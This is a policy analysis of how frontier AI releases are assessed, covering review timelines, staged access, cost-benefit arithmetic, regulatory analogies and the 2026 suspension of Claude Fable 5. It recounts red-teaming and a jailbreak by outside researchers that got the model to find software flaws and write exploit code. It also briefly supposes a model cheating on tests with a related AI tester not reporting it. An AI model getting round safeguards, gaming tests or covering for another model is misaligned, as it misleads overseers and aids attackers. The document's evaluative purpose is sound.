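The number of flaws found is a poor measure of benefit. An analyst would need to know how many repairs users installed, how many attacks those repairs prevented and how many of the flaws defenders would have found without Mythos Preview. The last number may be large, since customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product.

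Glasswing also revealed little about wider use. Its members were vetted organisations working on defence, so their experience could not show what criminals would attempt, whether safeguards would stop them or how much the model would help doctors and office workers. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model first, which would provide some of the missing evidence at lower risk. Outsiders initially learned even less because, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, confidentiality agreements prevented members from publishing what they found.

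### Who gets early access

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, with some input from the US government. For most of the organisations that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such organisations is a sensible way to protect many people through a few members, but it leaves out small organisations that run their own software. Power, water and healthcare were poorly represented until June. Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools.

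When a member of the group fixes a flaw in software that outsiders also use, the outsiders benefit once they install the patch. Until then, they may be in more danger than before, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. *The Oracle's Gambit* includes such attacks and finds that they matter most when people are slow to install patches.

Selected companies also gain an advantage over their competitors. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and for a time they could use a model that most of their rivals could not buy. Such companies may have a commercial reason to want access to stay restricted. A developer could limit the problem by publishing its selection criteria and setting an end date for the restriction, or by offering scan results to everyone while restricting the model. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually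 take over this kind of security work.

### Rare catastrophes

A trial is least informative about rare catastrophes, which dominate many estimates of expected cost. Suppose a model would cause one catastrophe a year on average if 100 million people used it. In a three-month trial with 10,000 similar users, the chance of seeing that catastrophe is about 1 in 40,000. An analyst who thought there was a 1% chance that the model was this dangerous should still put the chance at about 1% after a trial with no catastrophe. In practice the trial would be even less informative, because a developer that vets its users tries to exclude the people most likely to cause a catastrophe.

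Even a small trial can do great harm. Someone able to start a pandemic with the model's help could do as much damage whether they were one of a few trial users or one of 100 million customers. So could a thief who copied the weights during the trial. Evidence about what such people could do has to come from deliberate tests, such as red-teaming and uplift trials.

Early access can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe if somebody uses the time to prepare. Preparing for biological weapons, for example, could mean improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. But companies and governments in many countries would have to adopt the improved screening, which could take much longer than the 24 weeks that *The Oracle's Gambit* recommends for repairing software.

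## How long an assessment takes and how it could be shortened

An assessment can guide a release only if it ends before the launch, and frontier models now launch often. Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). A team that spent a month assessing each model would still have been working on the first when the second came out.

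### The time available

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order sets no period for a public launch, which may come weeks after this restricted release.

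An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that Trump had planned to sign the draft on May 21 but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks dropped his opposition once the limit was cut to 30 days.

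*AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), calls a 90-day review window "a real cost in a fast-moving race", because a company that takes part ships later than one that doesn't. The paper considers the delay worthwhile, but is less sure that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing body for AI, has enough staff for these reviews, since companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, 90-day reviews would keep about six models under examination at any time, and 30-day reviews about two.

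The official review also covers less than a cost-benefit analysis would. The order asks agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, CAISI already tests for biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. A cost-benefit analysis would need an estimate of the benefits from another source.

A government review delayed the broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26 but began with a small group of partners at the government's request. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the administration wanted to approve access customer by customer. News that it had cleared a broad launch came on July 8, 12 days after the planned date. The whole review took more than 12 days because OpenAI had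 shown officials the model before June 26.

Nobody can count on an assessment ending in 12 days, or in 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order doesn't specify what happens if the period ends with tests unfinished or if officials and the developer disagree. Formally, the developer can still release the model. But two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made the scheme voluntary in name only. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but still had not published it on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

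Anthropic's chief executive proposes a longer period, 60 to 90 days, but for a different decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that developers wait that long before they use a much more capable new model to improve future models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The wait is meant to keep AI systems from speeding up their own development too quickly, and a company could sell the model to customers throughout it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

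Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An assessment that delays a launch also cuts into that lead.

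### The time needed

The ranges below are rough. They draw on the tests and trials described in earlier sections and assume that the tests already exist.

| Work | Typical time | What takes the time | Possible within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of dangerous abilities | 1 to 7 days | Long agent runs, checks for cheating | Yes |
| Attacks on the safeguards | 1 to 3 weeks | Repairing what testers find, then testing again | Usually |
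| Expert red-teaming | 2 to 4 weeks | Finding and vetting specialists | Yes, with a standing panel |
| Human trial on computers | 1 to 5 months | Recruitment and grading | Rarely |
| Human trial in a laboratory | More than a year | Preparation, materials, weeks of sessions | No |
| Expert estimates for a harm model | 3 weeks to 3 months | Several rounds of estimates and discussion | Only as an update |
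| Estimate of marginal benefit | 1 to 6 weeks | Collecting real tasks and comparing models on them | An approximate one |
| Outside review of the finished assessment | 2 to 4 weeks | Questions and repeated tests | Yes, if nothing else uses the time |

The length of an assessment depends heavily on which steps run at the same time. Suppose a developer leaves out the human trials and the benefit estimate and allows 5 days for automated tests, 20 for red-teaming, 15 for attacks on safeguards, 30 for expert estimates and 15 for outside review. Done one after another, these steps take 85 days. If red-teaming, attacks on safeguards and expert estimates run at the same time, the total falls to 50. If the experts also made most of their estimates before the model was ready and need only a few days to update them, red-teaming becomes the slowest of the three and the total falls to 40. To get below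 30, the outside reviewers would have to read results as they arrive instead of waiting for a finished report.

### How fast is fast enough

A review is worth its delay if it is likely enough to change the decision and the change would be worth enough money. The invented assessment can illustrate the calculation. General release of that model had a net benefit, in billions of dollars, of 11 − 5000*p*, where *p* is the added probability of a catastrophe. Staged release, with 60 days of vetted access first, had a net benefit of 7.3 − 1250*p*. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is 0.5%.

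| Choice | If *p* = 0.01% | If *p* = 0.5% | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | $10.50 billion | −$14.00 billion | $5.60 billion |
| Staged release | $7.18 billion | $1.05 billion | $5.95 billion |
| The better of the two, knowing *p* | $10.50 billion | $1.05 billion | $8.61 billion |

Without a review, the developer should choose staged release. A review that revealed *p* would raise the expected result to $8.61 billion, so the information is worth $2.66 billion. Each day of delay costs $0.1 billion, because rivals match the model on day 120 whenever it launches. The longest delay worth accepting is therefore

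$$\frac{\$2.66 \text{ billion}}{\$0.1 \text{ billion per day}} \approx 27 \text{ days}$$

A delay also postpones some harm. If all the harm in the example builds up evenly over the 120 days, the limit rises to about 34 days.

The limit depends on what the developer believes about *p* before the review. If the developer were 99% sure that *p* was 0.01%, a perfect review would be worth only $0.15 billion, or a day and a half of delay. If *p* in the bad case were 2% instead of 0.5%, the review would be worth $6.2 billion and could take 62 days, partly because it could now lead the developer to withhold the model. A single review period for every model will therefore be too long for some and too short for others.

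The calculation counts benefits and harms to everyone, but a developer that loses sales during a delay and would pay for little of the damage from a catastrophe will prefer a shorter review.

Real reviews make mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that the review gives the right answer, whichever value of *p* is true. After a reassuring result the developer chooses general release, which beats staging by $3.325 billion if the result is right and does worse by $15.05 billion if it is wrong. In billions of dollars, the review is worth

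$$0.8a \times 3.325 - 0.2(1-a) \times 15.05 = 5.67a - 3.01$$

| Chance of a right answer | Value of the review | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2.66 billion | 27 days |
| 90% | $2.09 billion | 21 days |
| 80% | $1.53 billion | 15 days |
| 70% | $0.96 billion | 10 days |
| 60% | $0.39 billion | 4 days |

A review that is less than about 53% accurate is worth nothing, because a staged release would still be the better choice even after a reassuring result. A missed danger is about four and a half times as bad as a false alarm, but the developer thinks the model is four times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so the two error rates matter about equally.

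If the review runs while the developer is still finishing the model, it delays nothing, and its benefits need to exceed only its direct cost. That cost is usually tiny compared with the cost of a delay, and the largest laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. An early review may be less accurate because the model will still change. Even so, in this example, a review that ends on launch day and has an 80% chance of being right is worth $1.53 billion, more than the $1.46 billion for a perfect review that delays the launch by 12 days.

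The review can also run during the restricted stage. Suppose it starts when the vetted users get access and takes 30 days. The developer keeps to its plan unless the result is reassuring, in which case it opens the model to everyone 30 days early and gains roughly half of the $3.325 billion advantage of general release over staging. A reassuring result has an 80% chance, so a perfect review adds about $1.3 billion. Delaying all access for the same 30-day review would cost $0.34 billion more than the result is worth. Running the review alongside the first stage makes sense only if that stage is acceptable even when the model is dangerous, as it is here.

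By this reasoning, the June order places the government's 30 days when delay does the most harm, before even trusted partners have the model. The order also lets developers consult the government about models still under development, and a developer that does so early enough could avoid most of the delay.

### Drugs, pesticides and dangerous viruses

Older systems for judging risky products and research take far longer than 30 days.

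| Regime | Time | Cost | How benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug in the United States | Years of human trials, then 8 to 12 months of review | Roughly $1 billion to $2.6 billion per approved drug, including failures | The company must show that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks |
| New pesticide ingredient in the United States | About 11 years in all, of which review takes two to three | About $290 million, by an industry estimate | The law requires officials to weigh them |
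| US study of gain-of-function research | 19 months from the funding pause to final advice | $1.1 million for the main analysis | Described in words, without figures |
| AI model under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days | Not published | Not part of the cyber tests |

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six if the drug is urgently needed. The trials beforehand take most of the time and money. In 2020 the FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the manufacturers applied. The manufacturers had run in parallel stages of testing that normally follow one another, and had started production before they knew the results. The FDA accepted a median of only two months' follow-up after vaccination, so rarer and later side effects had to be found after the vaccine was in use.

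Pesticide registration is closer to a cost-benefit analysis. American law forbids unreasonable risks to people or the environment, "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using the product. For residues in food, officials must instead be reasonably certain of no harm. The Environmental Protection Agency generally doesn't ask makers of farm pesticides to prove that their products work, because it assumes that farmers won't keep buying useless ones. It studies benefits closely when the risks are high enough for the benefits to matter. AI assessors could likewise estimate benefits in detail only for models that add substantial harm.

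The study of gain-of-function research resembles a frontier AI assessment in its subject, because the experiments it covered might help prevent a pandemic or start one. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It then paid Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million to analyse the risks and benefits. The draft ran to more than 1,000 pages. A federal advisory board gave its final recommendations in May 2016, and in December 2017 the government replaced the pause with review of individual projects. Gryphon put numbers on many of the risks but not on the benefits, so nobody could calculate the net benefit. However, the analysis covered a whole class of experiments, so reviewers could use it again for each new proposal.

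### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

Before the June order, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines that comparison and defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a product can be sold. The threat of refusal gives companies a reason to test more, and to keep the regulator's trust for the sake of their later products.

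Drug approval depends on the product staying the same from the trial to the pharmacy, which drugs mostly do because each is a particular molecule. An AI model can change after approval when customers retrain it or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear how large a change should make it a new product. The company that changes it may also know less about it than the company that built it.

Drug regulators also know most of what might go wrong. Many drugs can damage the liver, for instance, and doctors have measured such damage in large numbers of patients for decades. No comparable set of warning signs exists for catastrophic harm from AI. Carpenter and Ezell count this mismatch among the greatest obstacles to drug-style approval, along with the difficulty of enforcement. Developers may not report a model, and regulators may have no power over foreign developers. A rejected drug usually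 goes unused, but someone could steal a model that its developer decided not to release.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove medicines from sale, added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Some conditions have also improved since they wrote. CAISI now tests models before release by agreement, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. But if a regulator took decades to learn what to measure, the models it studied would be replaced long before it finished.

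Drug regulators save time by using surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome people care about, such as tumour shrinkage for longer life. In some fields, the FDA approves most or all new drugs on such evidence. AI testers already do the same, without using the term, when they use a benchmark score to stand in for what a person could do with the model. But benchmark scores have been poorly tested as surrogates, and the biology trials gave very different results at a computer and in a laboratory.

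Approval on early evidence also relies on companies finishing the research afterwards. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. AI developers that release a model based on benchmark scores and promise a human trial later would have even less reason to complete the trial, since by then they would be selling another model.

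### Preparing before the model is finished

Analysts can fill in much of the harm formula before a new AI model exists, because police figures on ransomware gangs, the average loss per attack and the baseline success rate do not depend on it. SaferAI's researchers tied the remaining inputs to benchmark scores, so an analyst with a risk model like theirs could enter the new AI model's score and rerun the simulation in an afternoon.

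A prepared model covers only the threat pathways that somebody thought of. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the stress tests that financial authorities ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. The baseline figures also become outdated as criminals and companies adopt AI, and a benchmark can't measure further improvement once an AI model solves nearly all of it. An analyst would need to replace the benchmarks and baseline figures regularly, and leave time at each release to ask experts what the new AI model can do that no existing scenario includes.

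Testing during training saves even more time, because less work remains once the model is finished. Developers save intermediate versions and can test each one. Evaluators who already work inside the company can start without weeks of contracts and security checks. They can run slow studies, such as a trial with biologists, on the previous model or an early version of the new one.

An early test version may be weaker than the released one, because later training and better tools can add abilities. The developer therefore needs a safety margin and must repeat at least the automated tests on the final version. Suppose an early version gives attackers a 2% chance of success, and with past models that chance rose by up to half between that stage and launch. The analyst should then plan for 3%, and reopen the assessment if the final tests suggest a higher figure. Testers can't attack the safeguards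 until they are built. Giving outsiders early access also creates more opportunities for theft.

### Doing less for each model

Many releases are modest updates, for which an assessor could examine only what has changed. The FDA takes this approach to influenza vaccines, whose strains manufacturers update most years, and does not require a new trial of effectiveness each time. Anthropic similarly relied on red-teaming of an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview.

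When each model is compared only with its predecessor, small differences can add up unnoticed. If a test cannot detect an increase of less than 10% in attackers' chance of success, and each new model raises it by 9%, the chance almost doubles after eight releases (1.09⁸ ≈ 1.99). At Google's pace that autumn, eight releases would take about 14 weeks. The remedy is to compare every new model with the last one that had a full assessment, and to repeat the full assessment once the total change passes a set limit.

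Medical devices show what can happen without such a limit. American law lets a company sell many devices without clinical trials if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may itself have qualified the same way. DePuy sold its ASR XL hip implant under this rule and recalled it in 2010, after many patients had needed a second operation.

Lighter review for models behind the frontier would free time for those that advance it. Pesticide officials allow about four months for a product very similar to a registered one, but years for a new ingredient. If reviewers received 24 models a year and six advanced the frontier, spending 30 days on every model would take 720 days. Spending 30 days on each of those six and three days on each of the others would take 234 days.

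Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Davis Wright Tremaine warns that this secrecy lets the government widen or narrow the group without public notice. It also makes planning harder for developers, who cannot be sure whether their next model will need a month of review.

A model behind the frontier can still add harm. It may have weaker safeguards than the leading models, or be unusually good at chemistry in a way that a general score doesn't show. It may also be cheaper. A model that matches last spring's best at a fifth of the price won't make an attack more likely to succeed, but it may let criminals attempt more attacks. Light review should therefore cover price, safeguards and a few specialised tests as well as overall ability.

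Open-weight models need more caution. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for concern when testing them, because a developer cannot add controls after publishing the weights. Any shortcut that relies on finding mistakes after release, including a promise to finish a trial later, is unsuitable for these models. Delaying release for a few more weeks of testing may also sacrifice less of the benefit than it would for a closed model, since some benefits of open weights last long after newer models appear.

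### Using AI systems as testers and forecasters

AI systems already run many of the automated tests, and they could also build new tasks, search for ways around safeguards and read through records of a model's behaviour. They work in parallel and overnight, so tasks that take specialists weeks might take a day or two. But an AI tester based on the model being tested, or a close relative, may have the same blind spots. If the model cheats on tests, its relative may not report it. Developers can use a different company's model as a second tester and have people check a random sample of the results.

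Using AI systems to make the estimates saves even more time. SaferAI relied on simulated experts for eight of its nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, however, the simulated experts' estimate of the added risk was in some cases less than a tenth of the human experts' estimate.

A tenfold error doesn't always matter. In the invented assessment, general release is best as long as *p* is below about 0.1%. If simulated experts put *p* at 0.001%, the true figure could be ten times higher without changing the decision, so the developer could proceed without a human panel. If they put it at 0.03%, the true figure could be 0.3%, where staged release is better, so the developer should ask human experts before deciding. But the factor of ten comes from a single comparison, for one kind of crime. Nobody has made such a comparison for biological weapons or loss of control, so the developer would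 have to allow for a larger error there and consult human experts more often.

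## Whether the results can be trusted, and who should produce them

Better data and methods make an estimate more accurate, but whether people believe it depends on who made it, what they stood to gain and how much of the work others can check. A company's estimate can be accurate even if outsiders have no good reason to believe it, and an estimate from an independent assessor whom everyone trusts can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

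### Official forecasts of regulations

Cost-benefit analyses of AI releases have no track record yet. The nearest evidence comes from government regulation, where agencies have forecast costs and benefits for decades. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared official cost forecasts for 25 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety, with later studies of what the rules actually cost. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for six.

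Some cost forecasts were too high because companies found cheaper ways to comply than expected. Industry had put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions at up to $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 permits to emit a ton were selling for about $150. In other cases the agency had the wrong baseline or expected too many companies to comply, so the rule removed less pollution than predicted, which lowered its cost but probably also its benefits. Similarly, if a rival's AI model arrives a month earlier than the analyst assumed, the estimates of a release's marginal harm and marginal benefit will both be too high.

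Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports 34 further comparisons and finds a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Individual errors were much larger than that average suggests. Under a renewable fuels rule, the price of tradable fuel credits, an upper limit on the extra cost, rose to as much as 15 times the official estimate. For a paper mill rule, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predicted the fall in chloroform almost exactly, but benzene and similar pollutants fell only about half as much as predicted, and particulate matter did not fall significantly.

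Even these comparisons are uncertain, because researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, which Morgenstern calls the most demanding part of the work. Agencies also rarely check their own forecasts. Harrington and colleagues point out that agencies have little incentive to do so, and that the results might embarrass them. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) draws on peer-reviewed studies of the actual costs of 13 major EPA rules. Analysts of AI releases should expect errors at least as large as the agencies', since the agencies were forecasting the effects of familiar technologies on established industries.

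### Forecasts of AI

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
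| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

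Some groups did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual score of 40.7%. But respondents underestimated progress on the hacking benchmark Cybench by 20 percentage points. That error matters more for estimates of harm, because SaferAI's researchers tied part of their cyberattack models to Cybench scores.

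Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have erred less than forecasts of its capabilities, or in the other direction. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The modest results of Active Site's laboratory trial surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who tried to predict them. People may therefore underestimate what models can do and overestimate how soon those capabilities change what users accomplish. If so, an analyst can't correct a harm estimate by multiplying every part of it by the same factor.

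Testers can measure a finished model's abilities directly, so errors in forecasting AI progress mainly affect predictions of how soon rivals will catch up and users will build better tools for the model.

Choosing forecasters by their credentials doesn't solve the problem. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made predictions about AI, pandemics and other dangers. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI systems can now supply a second opinion of similar quality at little cost. But superforecasters did worse than AI experts on questions about AI progress, so AI systems' parity with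 superforecasters is little reason to rely on them for those questions.

### Why estimates of catastrophe are hard to check

Suppose one analyst puts the added chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% per release and another puts it at 1%. The next 24 releases cause no catastrophe. An observer who started out thinking the two analysts equally likely to be right should now favour the lower estimate, but only by 55% to 45%. Raising the odds to 20 to 1 would take about 330 releases without a catastrophe, and by then the models would have changed so much that the early releases would be poor evidence about the later ones.

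Counting how often an estimate was too high, as Harrington and colleagues did for regulations, would also mislead. A release with a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion loss has an expected harm of $5 billion. Even if that estimate is exactly right, about 999 of 1,000 such releases will cause no loss, and the estimate will look far too high for each of them.

Most of the other inputs lead to predictions that somebody can check within a year or so.

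| Input | A prediction to record before launch | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | The result of the next uplift trial | Months |
| Share of attackers whom safeguards stop | How soon testers find a way around the safeguards, and what it lets them do | Days to months |
| Number of attackers, attempts and damage | Reported losses from each type of crime | About a year |
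| Length of the lead over rivals | The date when a rival offers an equal model | Weeks to months |
| Advantage to users | Time saved in a randomised comparison with the next best model | Weeks to months |
| Cost of the safeguards | Share of harmless requests blocked | Days |

If a developer gives each of 20 predictions an 80% chance, about 16 should come true. If only 10 do, readers have reason to doubt its other probabilities too. A good record would not confirm an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because the final steps of the threat pathway would remain untested.

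### When a developer assesses its own model

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else and can test it earlier, but it loses sales if the assessment counts against release. In public works, forecasts by people who wanted a project to go ahead have often been too favourable. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, where local officials "grossly" overestimated passenger numbers and underestimated costs, which helped them win federal subsidies for large projects. According to the biographer Robert Caro, the New York official Robert Moses routinely gave legislators low estimates, then asked for more money once construction had started.

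Regulators' cost forecasts face more resistance because the companies that have to pay complain when an estimate is too low. People whom an AI release might harm can't object to a low estimate of that harm unless they know about the estimate.

An honest developer can also overestimate the net benefit of a release by choosing the option with the highest estimate. Suppose two release options would each bring a net benefit of $5 billion, and the analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be $3 billion too high or too low, independent of the other. The higher estimate will average $6.5 billion, which is $1.5 billion too high. Harrington and colleagues describe the same effect, known as the winner's curse, in public projects whose planners choose the components that look cheapest.

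Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much of an assessment can rest with the developer. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers contributed evidence, but the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided what the results meant for its risk assessment. Sixteen days after launch, Anthropic corrected "low" to "very low" in its summary of the risk from the model's own misaligned behaviour, to match a later chapter. Because the document summarises the main risks in words and gives no probability for either phrase, readers can't tell how much difference the correction makes.

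### When a government assesses the model

A government agency doesn't profit from a model's release, but it may lack the resources to assess the model. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts the budget of the US testing body CAISI at $15 million, calls this too small to assess models systematically, and recommends at least $100 million a year. The $15 million would pay for fewer than eight laboratory trials like Active Site's.

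Government testers also depend on the companies whose models they test. In June 2026 Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with the government's evaluators, and computing power for the tests. This help is useful, but a developer that supplies it can influence what officials examine and how quickly.

Politics can also affect the result. Officials may go easy on a company they like or punish one they don't, and even an honest decision can look biased if they don't explain it. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 raised this suspicion.

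### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump's executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers that passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more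 than 1,000 hours. One outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of them. But the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test, and Anthropic warned that it was probably impossible to rule one out.

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends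 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. In response to their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Sexton notes that the officials who received Amazon's warning had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

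Anthropic replied on the day of the order that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It called the technique narrow and argued that the standard behind the order would stop almost every new frontier release if applied to all companies. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, could write the same demonstration.

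On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

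Anthropic's defence is that the bypass added almost no harm because attackers could already get the same help from eight other models. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but outsiders can repeat it on the public models. The comparison doesn't show whether the bypass was a sign that a more serious one would work. That possibility might have justified a pause to investigate. Officials never published their reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether this was their concern.

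The same argument counts against the new classifier. If the bypass gave attackers nothing new, blocking it prevents very little harm, while programmers lose some legitimate help. On Anthropic's own account, the classifier would fail a cost-benefit test unless it also stops more dangerous techniques or its main benefit was getting the model back online.

A rough calculation can show what the suspension had to achieve. Suppose 100 million people used Fable 5 and each valued it at $60 a year more than the next best model. Losing it for 19 days would cost them about $310 million. If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, as in the invented assessment, the suspension was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of one by more than about 1 in 16,000, or prevented an equivalent amount of harm from ordinary crime. The user numbers are invented, but the government could have made this calculation with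 real ones.

### What the public record left out

A written cost-benefit record would have let outsiders judge both the launch and the suspension. The two sides published only parts of one.

| Item | From Anthropic | From the US government |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A general and a restricted version, without estimates for delay or other alternatives | No comparison |
| Baseline | Earlier Claude models and some rival models | None stated |
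| Added harm | Test results and verbal ratings such as "low" | An unspecified security concern |
| Added benefit | Examples, without a total | None |
| Safeguards | Hours of testing, sessions affected, success against one technique | No published test results |
| Decision rule | Capability thresholds and a general aim that benefits should exceed costs | None stated |
| Means of appeal | Not applicable | Private negotiations |

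The missing benefit estimate is striking because Anthropic had promising material for one. It reported that Fable 5 had converted a very large body of code for the payments company Stripe in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. But one case isn't enough to estimate how many customers have such work, or how much of it Opus 4.8 could have done.

The government did not disclose enough for anyone to check its decision. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that no one knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5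 and Mythos 5*. His statement did not give the criteria for approval.

Anthropic had an earlier dispute with the Department of War, and Sexton asks whether the administration would have issued the same order about OpenAI. He has no proof that the dispute influenced the order, and the government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month. A published standard would have made it much easier to test the accusation.

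Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The first criterion would make the comparison with other models part of the assessment from the start. The scale does not yet include the harm of blocking legitimate work.

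### Ways to make an assessment credible

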